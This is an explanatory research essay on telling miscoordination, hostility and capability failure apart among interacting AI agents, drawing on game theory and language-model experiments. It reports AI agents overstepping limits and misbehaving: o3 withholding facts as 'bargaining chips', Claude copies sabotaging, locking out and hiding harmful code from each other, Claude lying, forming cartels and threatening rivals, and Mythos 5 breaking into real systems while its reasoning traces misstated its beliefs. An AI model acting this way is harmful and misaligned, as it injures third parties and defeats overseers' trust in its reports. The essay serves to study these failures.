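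In a common-interest version of a game, all agents receive the same payoff, so they have no competing interests. In the bar game, for example, every agent could score a point when exactly two of the four make requests, and nothing otherwise. If the agents still overload the system, competing interests can't be the reason. They may be unable to choose differently from each other, which the experimenter could test by assigning turns. If the overloads stop in the common-interest version, competing interests probably contributed to the original failure.

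That inference is weaker for GPT-4. If both players earned 10 points for matching on either option and GPT-4 then followed the alternating program, this would show that having a favourite had interfered with its earlier play. It would not show that GPT-4 had been pursuing its own interests, because it had earned 35 fewer points by sticking to its favourite.

### Hostility excused as incompetence

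Observers can also mistake deliberate harm for a blunder. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* reports that across six economic games, models that reasoned explicitly cooperated less than models that didn't, and that in repeated games, groups with more reasoning agents earned less in total. If models usually failed to cooperate because they were unable to, better reasoning should have made them cooperate more.

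An observer who saw only round ten could also mistake the last-round defections by Google's Gemini 3 models for errors by a reliable partner. Affonso found that the models' written reasoning often mentioned trust and reputation through round nine, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round ten. This shift is strong evidence of a deliberate choice, though self-interest explains it just as well as hostility does.

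In the same study, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time after its opponent had defected. Affonso couldn't determine why. The pattern could look like contempt for cooperative partners, but it also made the model easy to exploit.

An agent that means harm has a reason to seem incompetent and could fail a comprehension test on purpose, so it helps to look at who gains from its errors. An agent that can't do the arithmetic should sometimes take too few fish and sometimes too many. If its errors nearly always favour itself, they may be deliberate, although a simple bias could produce the same pattern.

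Researchers can then ask the agent to do the same calculation for a stranger. If it gets the answer right as an adviser but takes too much when it fishes for itself, lack of skill becomes a weaker explanation. It is still possible, because GPT-4 recognised its partner's pattern later as a player than as an observer, even though it gained nothing from being slower as a player.

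## Automating one side of an exchange to locate the failure

When agents fail to help each other, a researcher can automate one side of the exchange and see whether the failure disappears. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, did this with teams of language models that were instructed to cooperate and lost nothing by helping each other.

### Ten agents and a hundred facts

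Ten copies of one model played the staff of a fictional company for 20 rounds. There were 100 facts, such as a department's budget, and each agent started with a different set. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four particular facts. On its turn, an agent could ask for facts, send facts and submit finished tasks as often as it liked. A public directory listed which facts each agent held. Each finished task earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it, but every agent's instructions were to maximise the company's total revenue.

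Sending a fact carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. A purely selfish agent therefore had no reason to grant or refuse a request, while an agent that followed its instructions would grant every request.

Yadav and colleagues compared the models with a program that asks for every missing fact, sends whatever others ask for and submits each task as soon as it can. The program needs two rounds per task, one to ask and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. It averaged 204, slightly more than expected because facts spread as the game went on.

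There seems to be a better procedure than the one the paper calls perfect play, which completes 204 tasks. If every agent sent all its facts to everyone in the first round, each could finish two tasks in each of the other 19 rounds, for a total of about 380 across all agents. The 204 figure is still a fair standard for agents that send facts only when asked.

### Automatic requests and automatic replies

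The researchers then ran two altered versions of the game. With automatic requests, the software asked for every missing fact in every round, and the models decided what to send. This was meant to isolate willingness to help. With automatic replies, the software truthfully answered every request, and the models only had to ask for facts and submit tasks. This was meant to isolate skill. The table shows the tasks finished as a percentage of 204, averaged over five runs:

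| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| **o3-mini** | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| **o3** | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash seems willing to help but bad at asking. OpenAI's o3 shows the opposite pattern. GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both versions. Without automation, it submitted only 11% of its *ready* tasks, those for which it already held all four facts.

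Across all eight models in the experiment, general ability barely correlated with tasks finished (r = 0.16). Eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship, and all of them date from 2025 or earlier.

### Whether the models withheld facts on purpose

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini chose to withhold facts. For o3, the private notes that agents wrote each round support this. The researchers searched 8,807 notes for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first, and found them in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one note, o3 called a fact "a great bargaining chip". Such notes may not show what caused a choice, but they fit deliberate withholding better than an inability to send facts.

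The evidence that o3-mini deliberately withheld information is much weaker. Only 0.1% of its notes contained such phrases. When requests were automated, its agents answered 76.5% of them, down from 94.6%, but finished only a third as many tasks. A rough calculation from the number of messages per task gives about 350 replies with automatic requests and about 220 without. If the agents sent more facts but finished fewer tasks, unwillingness to send them is a poor explanation for the drop.

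The agents may have been overloaded. With automatic requests, o3-mini submitted only 60.7% of its ready tasks, down from 95.4%. An agent that doesn't submit a ready task loses its own revenue, so neither selfishness nor a wish to outdo the others explains the drop. The models also had to put all their actions for a turn into one strictly formatted reply, so a single formatting error may have discarded both the facts they meant to send and the tasks they meant to submit.

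The appendix doesn't settle the matter. One table gives o3-mini's response rate without automation as 70.5% instead of 94.6%, apparently for the same runs. If 70.5% is right, automating requests did not make o3-mini less responsive. Its submission rate probably fell only slightly when the number of agents doubled to 20, although another table shows a drop from 95.4% to 46.8%, which would suggest overload. The 46.8% matches o3-mini's 187 finished tasks divided by 400, the approximate standard for 20 agents, and the same calculation for ten agents gives 51.4%.

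Unsubmitted tasks also affect the results for o3. When requests were automated, it answered 61.7% of them but submitted only 42.6% of its ready tasks. If each request had an independent 61.7% chance of an answer and the software repeated unanswered requests every round, four missing facts would take about 2.7 rounds to arrive instead of one. The agents should then finish a little over half as many tasks as the program, but they finished only 15.2% as many. Either o3 kept refusing to send particular facts, or much of the loss came from tasks it failed to submit.

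When replies were automatic, o3 submitted every ready task, so it knew how to submit them. But the agents also had less to do in that version, because they no longer had to answer requests. A third version that automated only the submissions would show how much of the loss came from each cause.

### What o3 may have misunderstood

One of o3's notes reads, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Waiting didn't help o3 retain anything, because the rules let senders keep what they send. But the prompt in the appendix doesn't include that rule, and its instructions use the word "transfer" for sending facts to other agents. An agent that expected to lose a fact by sending it could reasonably finish its own task first, even if it was acting in the company's interest.

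The appendix also includes a sample of what an agent sees mid-game. Facts the agent has already sent are still on its list, so an attentive model could have worked out the rule. However, the list omits two facts the agent has received, so the sample may be a mock-up rather than a real record.

Yadav and colleagues find o3's trading language surprising because the game had no market or financial framing. But the prompt included a revenue goal and a board showing every agent's earnings in dollars, which may have suggested a contest.

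### Three remedies

The researchers tried three changes. The first added a plain statement of the procedure: ask for everything you need, send what others ask for, and submit as soon as you can. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each fact. The third hid the revenue board, public notices and the agent's own earlier notes. These are the results for o3, with the last column calculated by dividing finished tasks by the submission rate:

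| Change | Tasks finished | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted | Tasks that became ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 34.4 | 60.1% | 44.6% | 77 |
| **Procedure stated** | 62.8 | 56.5% | 73.3% | 86 |
| **Bonus for sending** | 100.0 | 68.6% | 77.4% | 129 |
| **Revenues and notes hidden** | 42.0 | 51.2% | 53.1% | 79 |

Stating the procedure raised o3's output by 82.6%, mostly because o3 submitted more of its ready tasks. This suggests that it had misunderstood what to do. But it answered no more requests than before, even though the instructions now told it to send what others asked for. This supports deliberate withholding, although the added text still didn't explain that senders keep a copy of what they send.

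The bonus raised output by 190.7% and gives better evidence about motive. Submission rates were similar with the bonus and with the stated procedure, but 129 tasks became ready with the bonus and 86 with the procedure, so more facts must have reached the agents that needed them. Paying an agent shouldn't help much if it can't keep up with requests. The response rates alone are too uncertain to show this, since the rate without any change has a margin of error of 10.6 points.

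Even so, the bonus doesn't show that o3 had been selfish. The agents also learned from it that sending was worth doing, and if they counted it as company revenue, their instructions gave them a new reason to send. Even a slight wish to be ahead could explain the earlier withholding, since that is enough to prevent helping when helping is free, as in the joy-of-destruction game. If a fact is worth a quarter of a $10,000 task to the recipient, a spiteful agent that maximises x − sy (its own payoff minus s times the recipient's) would send it for $1,000 whenever s is below 0.4.

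The best reading is that o3 deliberately held back some facts as bargaining tools, perhaps because it misunderstood the rules. Researchers could test for a misunderstanding by adding one sentence to the prompt saying that senders keep a copy of the facts they send. If o3 then answered nearly every request, misunderstanding would be the better explanation.

### Alignment and capability in delegation games

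*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates willingness from skill mathematically. In a *delegation game*, several people (the principals) each hand their choices to an AI agent. In one example, two self-driving cars choose between the motorway, worth 6 to each car, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If one took the beach road instead, they would average 4.

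Four measures, each from 0 to 1, describe what can go wrong:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| **Individual alignment** | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's |
| **Individual capability** | How close an agent comes to its best possible payoff, given what the others do |
| **Collective alignment** | How similar the agents' preferences are to each other |
| **Collective capability** | How far the agents improve on the worst equilibrium by working together |

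An agent's individual capability is (actual − worst) / (best − worst), where actual is the payoff it gets, and worst and best are the lowest and highest payoffs its choices could give it. Two cars on the motorway each score 1, but their collective capability is 0 because they do no better than the only equilibrium. It would be 1 if they agreed to take different routes.

Let w* be the best average payoff the agents can reach, w₀ their average in the worst equilibrium, and w_ε the worst average when they make mistakes of a given size. If the agents' payoffs are on the same scale as their principals', the principals' average loss is at most

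M + (w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − C)(w* − w₀),

where C is collective capability and M grows as the agents' preferences move away from their principals'. The three terms correspond to agents with the wrong goals, agents that make mistakes and agents that can't work together. All three can produce the same loss.

In these terms, an o3 agent that withholds facts to get ahead has low individual alignment, because its instructions were to maximise the company's revenue. An agent that can't keep up with its messages has low individual capability. Results from the version with automatic requests aren't enough on their own to tell these two problems apart.

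Sourbut and colleagues found capability much harder to estimate than alignment. A researcher needs better outcomes for comparison, which agents of fixed ability may never produce, and watching agents only together doesn't show how they would do alone. Automating one side helps because a program can supply those better outcomes. But Sourbut and colleagues estimated alignment from records of the agents' real payoffs. Nobody has such records for o3, so its willingness to cooperate is harder to measure than its skill.

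### What the method needs

Automation works best when an exchange has separate roles that a program can take over one at a time, such as asking for a fact and sending it. In bargaining, an offer is both a request and a reply, so automating the replies means replacing the other bargainer. Ali's voting game would suit automation better than bargaining, because requesting, proposing and voting were separate steps.

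The program must also play its role well, so researchers need to know the best policy, or at least a good one. Finding one is easy when the best reply is always to send the fact, but harder when the two parties have different standards of fairness.

Automating one side should also leave the rest of the task unchanged. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, shows how much a scripted partner can matter. Each agent has a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Its partner can identify the unsafe option by taking a penalty k and giving up a small reward, and can then post a warning. Malenfant scripted the partners so that only one agent's choice affected the result, then varied that agent's share of the team's reward. Helping increased the agent's net reward only if its share was above 0.35 + k.

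GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below this threshold and always helped when it was just above. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping left it worse off. Both models understood the payoffs perfectly, so the difference probably reflects their willingness to help. But a model that helps a scripted partner may not help a real one. In the full game, which had no scripted partners, Fable 5 looked up the unsafe option only 55.6% of the time even when k was zero, and its teams never succeeded.

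The method could also help when agents say nothing to each other. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of a model the same mathematical problems and an optional message board. Models that did better alone tended to post more, and the average score of Google's Argon 4 rose from 0.63 to 0.94 with the board. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 posted nothing. They may have been unwilling to share, but the prompt didn't mention any other agents, so they may not have expected anyone to read their posts. Posting every agent's results automatically would show whether these models can use shared information. Telling them about the other agents would test whether they are willing to share it.

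If the roles can't be separated, researchers can instead look for the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines a decisive error as the agent and the moment responsible for a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes how to find such a step by having the agent choose again at that point and measuring how the outcomes change. Neither method shows why the agent went wrong, because a refusal and a mistake can have the same effect on the outcome.

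## When agents take interference for attack

An agent whose work keeps disappearing has to work out why, and it may mistake an accident for an attack. If it retaliates, the other party then has a real attack to respond to, and a fight can start even though nobody meant any harm at first.

### Three languages for one program

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model incompatible jobs. Each copy had its own virtual machine and had to convert the same Python server program, which ran on a fourth machine, into a different language, either Rust, Go or TypeScript. None of the copies knew about the others at the start. Anthropic watched each group for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

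All the models soon assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose. They began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own, by locking each other out, shutting down each other's programs and disguising harmful code. The sabotage grew more aggressive as they responded to each other. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Force** | One agent locked the others out |
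| **Passivity** | All but one agent gave up |
| **Truce** | All the agents agreed on a way to end the dispute |
| **Not settled** | The dispute was still going on when time ran out |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. But the 98% includes runs in which one agent won by force and then undid what it had done, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5 rarely attacked. Anthropic found that Mythos-class models often locked the others out before resolving the dispute productively.

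In many of the runs that ended well, the agents had realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They apologised in notes attached to the code, removed their harmful programs, explained the clash and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly". The instructions still conflicted, so the mistaken belief that the others were hostile had probably helped to keep the fight going. However, Anthropic didn't control which agents realised this, and agents that are more inclined to make peace may also be more inclined to look for an innocent explanation.

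An agent may still consider force after realising that the others are colleagues. In one run, Mythos Preview considered revoking the others' access. It noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable.

A truce could also fail the users who set the tasks. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest between the three versions. In one, the Rust agent proposed the contest because it expected Rust to win, and reminded itself not to appear to choose self-serving measures. The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their jobs. As *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out, two of the three users would not have got what they asked for.

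### Why a colleague can look like an attacker

Suppose an agent's version of the program disappears three times in a row. At first the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the system is faulty, a 9% chance that a colleague has a conflicting job and a 1% chance that somebody is attacking. A faulty system would erase each version with probability 10%, while a colleague or an attacker would replace it every time. By Bayes' rule, the agent's beliefs should change as follows:

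| Explanation | Before | After three losses |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault** | 90% | 1% |
| **Colleague with a conflicting job** | 9% | 89% |
| **Attacker** | 1% | 10% |

The losses are good evidence against a fault, but they don't help distinguish the colleague from the attacker. An agent that never considered the colleague would put the chance of an attack at about 92%. This fits Anthropic's explanation that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 behaved as they did because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. If that is right, conflicting instructions led to a fight because of a capability failure.

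Retaliation then makes the mistake harder to correct. If the first agent shuts down a colleague's programs, the colleague has much better evidence of hostility than the first agent had. Copies of one model are also likely to reach the same wrong conclusion at about the same time.

Robert Jervis described similar mistakes by states in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Leaders tend to see other governments as more unified and their actions as more carefully planned than they are, so they mistake accidents and confusion for parts of a plan. When another state's action hurts them, they tend to assume it was aimed at them and overlook the possibility that it was a response to something they did. Each side also thinks its own precautions are obviously defensive.

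### Two classifications of the same fight

Under Hammond's definition, the agents' different goals rule out miscoordination. A run that never settled was conflict, because drawing lots for the language would have given every agent a better chance of success. Whether a run that one agent won by force was conflict depends on what the agents cared about. If each agent cared only about getting its own language, the result was on the Pareto frontier, like the successful blackmail described earlier, so the run was not conflict despite the sabotage. If all three also cared about the damage and the wasted hours, the run was conflict.

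Sorting by cause gives different answers for different stages of the same run:

| Stage | What happened | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** | The agents received incompatible goals | No failure yet |
| **First clashes** | They replaced each other's work without knowing about each other | Miscoordination, if all would have accepted a better arrangement |
| **Sabotage** | They chose to harm agents that they took for attackers | Deliberate conflict, based on a false belief |

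The later truces suggest that many of the agents would have accepted a better arrangement, such as asking a human to choose the language. The sabotage was deliberate, though done for a mistaken reason. It seems to have been meant to protect the agents' own work, since an agent that simply wanted the others to fail would have had little reason to undo a successful lockout.

### Controls that would separate the stages

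Anthropic compared different models on the same task, so the results don't show how much of the sabotage came from the incompatible goals and how much from misreading. Changing the task would help:

| Change | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Tell the agents about each other and their instructions at the start | Whether incompatible goals are enough to cause sabotage |
| Give all three the same language | Whether clashes cause sabotage when the goals are compatible |
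| Replace the rivals with random faults | Whether an agent sees an attacker where there is none |
| Use a scripted rival that replaces the agent's work but never retaliates | Whether the fight needs retaliation to escalate |
| Reveal the conflicting instructions halfway through some runs, chosen at random | Whether recognising them causes truces |

The random faults should erase work about as often as a real rival would, because rare faults would give an agent less reason to suspect anyone. Information about the other agents should also be neutral, because a message that calls them "colleagues" might encourage cooperation as well as correct a false belief.

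These tests would still be weak evidence of how often such fights happen in ordinary use. Anthropic based the design on behaviour it had seen in a real deployment, but the researchers deliberately gave the agents contradictory tasks and enough control over the server to lock each other out. They also tested only Claude models.

### One slip between two tit-for-tat players

Game theorists study accidental harm by adding *noise* to repeated games, so that a player's choice sometimes turns into its opposite. Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) made *tit-for-tat* famous after the strategy won two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move in each later round.

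Later work looked for strategies that cope better with noise. *Tit-for-two-tats* defects only after the other player has defected twice in a row. *Win-stay, lose-shift* cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round, and otherwise defects. Suppose Ann and Ben use the same strategy, and Ann means to cooperate in round two but defects by accident. Their moves are then as follows, with C for cooperation, D for defection and Ann's move first:

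| Round | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-two-tats | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| **2 (Ann slips)** | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| **3** | C, D | C, C | D, D |
| **4** | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| **5** | C, D | C, C | C, C |

The tit-for-tat players punish each other in turn until one of them slips again. With the earlier payoffs, each alternates between 5 and 0, so they average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another slip may restore cooperation, or it may leave them both defecting for 1 point each. If slips are random and equally likely to reverse either move, the players eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four combinations of moves. Their long-run average is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, however rare the slips are.

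Anyone who saw only rounds three to five might take the players for enemies, just as they might with the friends who kept swapping concerts. The cause is in round two, but the record of that round shows only a defection, not the reason for it.

### How people respond to possible accidents

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the software sometimes reversed a choice. Players knew how often this happened and learned when it had happened to them, but not when it had happened to their partner. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner between 3 and 8, depending on the version. With a benefit of 8 points, players responded to defection as follows:

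| Chance of a reversal | Kept cooperating after partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after defecting in response |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 42% | 19% |
| **1 in 16** | 77% | 47% |
| **1 in 8** | 66% | 32% |

People were more patient when a defection might have been an accident, and many said afterwards that this was why they had let the first one pass. But patience also depended on the stakes. With the same 1-in-8 chance of a reversal, only 29% let a first defection pass when cooperation gave the partner just 3 points. Whether people retaliate is therefore an imperfect guide to whether they think the harm was intended. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to FORRT's replication atlas entry for *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*.

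A follow-up experiment removed the doubt about intentions. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, kept the 1-in-8 chance of a reversal but showed players what their partner had meant to do. These are the overall rates of cooperation:

| Benefit to the partner | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions shown | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 points** | 32% | 60% | 49% |
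| **8 points** | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Showing players their partners' intentions brought cooperation back to about the level of a game without errors. When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, 82% of players' next choices matched the intended move. Most of the damage from errors therefore came from doubt about what partners had meant, not from the lost points. However, the figures for hidden intentions came from the 2012 experiment, so differences between the two groups of participants could explain part of the gap.

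The same data give a rough idea of how much defection was not due to misreading. Rand and colleagues estimated that when intentions were hidden, 29% of players always defected in the version with the smaller benefit and 23% in the version with the larger one. When intentions were shown, the estimates fell to 18% and 10%. Players who always defected even when intentions were shown may have been selfish or may have expected everyone else to defect, but they could not have mistaken a partner's slip for a deliberate defection.

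Hidden intentions can also protect players who mean to defect. With the smaller benefit and hidden intentions, always defecting is the only equilibrium, because players can't punish deliberate defections reliably enough without also punishing accidents. Showing intentions makes cooperation an equilibrium as well. So part of the improvement may have come from better incentives rather than fewer mistakes about partners.

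Some players kept punishing accidents even when they could see that their partner had meant to cooperate. In the version with the smaller benefit, about 15% of players used a strategy that counted accidental defections against their partner. They may have disliked falling behind, or feared that the partner would expect retaliation and defect first.

The description of an accident also affects how intentional it seems. Rand and colleagues asked 96 people online to rate how intentional a bad result was when the player had chosen to cooperate. The average rating was 2.27 out of 7 when the instructions described the random event as an error, but 3.33 when they described it as a lottery between two results. An agent may similarly judge a lost file differently depending on whether the log entry contains the word "fault" or another user's name.

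Players who can't see each other's intentions can still talk about them. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017), players could announce their intended moves in a noisy repeated game. Most messages were honest, although most participants lied at least occasionally. Messages increased cooperation when the benefits of cooperating were high and reduced it when they were low. Other agents should therefore give a saboteur's apology less weight than a record of what it was trying to do, or than the removal of its harmful code, which they can check.

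### The cost of forgiving a real attacker

Patience can also be exploited. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against somebody who uses tit-for-two-tats never defects twice in a row, so the victim never retaliates. With the earlier payoffs and no slips, the exploiter averages 4 points a round and the victim 1.5.

In Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, forgiveness did better than constant defection only when cooperation was valuable enough. When the benefit of cooperation was 8 points, they estimated that the forgiving strategy tit-for-two-tats would earn 29.7 points per game against the mix of strategies people used, compared with 21.0 for constant defection. When the benefit was 3 points, they estimated that tit-for-two-tats would earn only 1.5, compared with 3.7 for constant defection.

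Developers of AI agents face a similar trade-off. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), warns that overeager agents may turn increasingly subtle mistakes into conflict, even in settings meant to be cooperative. But training agents to resist exploitation can also have bad effects. In a simulated business competition, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training, but that doesn't show which one was responsible.

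How patient an agent should be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let q be the chance that the other party is an attacker, L the loss from forgiving an attacker, and R the loss from retaliating against an innocent party. If the right response costs nothing in either case, forgiving is better when

qL < (1 − q)R, or q < R / (R + L).

Suppose R is 10. If an attacker could do only 5 points of further damage, the agent should forgive unless it is more than 67% sure of an attack. If the attacker could lock it out permanently, doing 40 points of damage, the threshold falls to 20%. The agent that considered that a colleague might have a conflicting job put the chance of an attack at 10%, so it should hold back in both cases, while the agent that overlooked this possibility put it at 92% and would retaliate in both. Backups and limits on what agents can do to each other would reduce L, making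 it safer for an agent to wait and ask who else is working on the program.

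## Combining the tests on one failed interaction

No single test separates all the causes of a failure. The table shows the result to expect from each test under each cause. Bold marks diagnostic results, which are expected under few of the other causes.

| Cause | Add messages | Pair each agent with its own copy | Make interests identical | Remove any gain from harm | Check comprehension | Automate one side |
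|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incompatible conventions** | **Failure ends** | **Failure ends** | No change | No change | Passes | Ends if the program uses the other agent's rule |
| **Fear of the other player** | **Failures fall, most with two-way talk** | No change | Failures often fall | Attacks stop if they no longer protect the attacker | Passes | Ends if the agent knows the program will cooperate |
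| **Incompatible demands** | **Failures fall, then level off** | Ends only if the agents had different standards of fairness | Failure ends | Blocking stops | Passes | Ends if the program gives way |
| **Private information or inability to commit** | No change | No change | Failure ends | Fighting stops | Passes | No change unless the program can prove what it says |
| **Hostile preference** | No change, or more failures | No change unless the agent spares its copies | Ends unless the hostility is strong | **Harm continues** | Passes, unless the agent feigns confusion | Ends only if the program replaces the hostile agent |
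| **Capability failure** | No change unless a message supplies the missing idea | No change | No change unless the new game is easier | Mistakes continue | **Fails** | Ends only if the program replaces the weak agent |

These tests can't identify private information or an inability to commit as the cause of the failure. That requires a different experiment, one that reveals the hidden facts or makes a promise enforceable. Making the agents' interests identical also can't detect mild hostility. Suppose an agent maximises x − sy, where x is its own payoff and y is the other agent's. If both receive the same payoff z, this equals (1 − s)z, so the agent prefers success whenever s is below 1.

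### Two purchasing agents and a lost discount

Suppose a flour supplier offers two bakeries a joint discount of $10,000. Bakery A is ordering 600 sacks and bakery B is ordering 400. Each bakery's AI purchasing agent tells the supplier how much of the discount its own bakery should get, without talking to the other agent. If the claims add up to more than $10,000, the supplier withdraws the offer. A's agent claims $6,000 and B's agent claims $5,000, so both bakeries pay full price.

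The agents may have followed different rules, with A dividing the discount by order size and B dividing it equally. In that case, they miscoordinated if either would have given way had it known the other's claim. Each may instead have known about both rules and gambled that the other would claim less. Or, since the bakeries are competitors, one agent may have wanted the other firm to pay more.

The easiest step is to check that the supplier received the claims the agents made. Software errors like those Pechon-Elkins and Chun found would spoil every later test. The investigator can then ask each agent what both firms would get if the claims were $6,000 and $5,000. A wrong answer is good evidence of a capability failure, but a right answer is only weak evidence against one.

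The next test is to let the agents send messages, because this adds only one step to the original game and should produce nearly opposite results under miscoordination and hostility. Only one agent should send messages in each run, and each should do so in half of the runs, so that clashing announcements don't confuse the result.

If messages work, the main question is whether the agents had different rules or were holding out. Pairing each agent with its own copy helps to answer it. Two agents that divide by order size will claim $6,000 and $4,000, and two that divide equally will claim $5,000 each. But if an agent picks whichever rule favours its own firm, its copies will claim $6,000 and $5,000 and lose the discount again.

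If messages don't resolve the failure, the investigator has to separate incompatible demands from hostility. To test for incompatible demands, the supplier could promise each firm $5,000 as long as the claims fit together, so that no agent can gain by holding out for more. Testing for hostility takes more work because it needs a new game, such as one where an agent chooses whether to spend $1,000 of its firm's money to cost another firm $3,000. The other firm should be in a different market, since a purely profit-seeking agent might pay to weaken a competitor.

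Automation is least useful here because a program that always claims $4,000 for firm B would secure the discount whatever A's agent was trying to do.

### A worked update

Suppose that after the comprehension check, the investigator puts the probability of miscoordination at 0.5, incompatible demands at 0.3 and hostility at 0.2. These figures, and the chances that messages restore agreement under each cause, are only illustrative. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities change as follows:

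| Cause | Before | Chance that messages work | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Miscoordination** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 / 0.62 ≈ 0.73 | 0.05 / 0.38 ≈ 0.13 |
| **Incompatible demands** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 / 0.62 ≈ 0.24 | 0.15 / 0.38 ≈ 0.39 |
| **Hostility** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 / 0.62 ≈ 0.03 | 0.18 / 0.38 ≈ 0.47 |

After a success, hostility is very unlikely, but there is still about a one in four chance that the agents had been holding out. After a failure, hostility is the most likely single explanation, but its probability is still slightly below half, so it would be a mistake to accuse either agent of hostility at this point.

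The probabilities change if messages also affect the agents' motives, for instance because an agent dislikes breaking a promise. Suppose this raises the chance that messages work to 0.7 for incompatible demands and 0.5 for hostility. If messages succeed, the probabilities of miscoordination, incompatible demands and hostility are 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13, so hostility is about four times as likely as in the earlier calculation. If messages fail, the probabilities are 0.21, 0.38 and 0.42. If messages worked 90% of the time whatever the cause, the test would leave the starting probabilities unchanged.

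The result therefore depends on how well the investigator can estimate these chances. The investigator can estimate them by running the same test on agents whose instructions give them a known rule, demand or wish to harm. This method is imperfect because an agent instructed to be hostile may respond to messages differently from one that became hostile in training.

### What a reasoning trace is worth

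Many models write out a *reasoning trace* before they answer. If A's agent had written that it wanted firm B to lose the discount, hostility would be a much more likely explanation. But traces can omit what drove a choice. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models' traces disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical case where a misleading hint changes the model's answer but barely changes the trace.

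*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work finding that traces tend to be more faithful when a model needs the written steps to do the task. A purchasing agent needs little reasoning to choose a share of a discount, so its trace for that choice may be less reliable than its trace for a hard calculation.

An investigator can test a trace by changing the factor the agent called decisive, as *Position* (2026) describes. Suppose A's agent wrote that it claimed $6,000 because its firm had placed the larger order. If it claims $4,000 when its firm has the smaller order, that supports its explanation. If it argues for an equal split instead, order size was probably not the real reason.

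Anthropic corrected a conclusion that had relied too much on traces. During security exercises, a configuration error left several Claude models connected to the internet, and they broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic first reported that the models appeared to have believed the targets were simulated, since they had regularly said so. It later concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief. During the attacks, Claude Mythos 5 judged only about 1% of the outputs it received to be signs of the real internet. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time, judged 79% of them to be real.

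Anthropic then replayed the transcript with edits. Adding evidence at one point that the internet was real raised the share of traces in which the model acknowledged this from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. The model's stated belief therefore had little effect on its actions, although stating outright that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading malicious code by its original route.

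*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between what the model said and what it did. It covers a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where the model had tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. As the researchers added evidence that the person was real and uninvolved, the model more often said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm, but it still attacked in every run they observed, even after 16 such additions. A purchasing agent's assurance that it would never harm another firm is therefore weak evidence.

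Mythos 5 was pursuing an assigned task, and the harm was a means or a side effect, so this evidence doesn't show that it wanted to hurt anyone. But a lack of hostile words doesn't rule out deliberate conflict. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

### Agents that suspect a test

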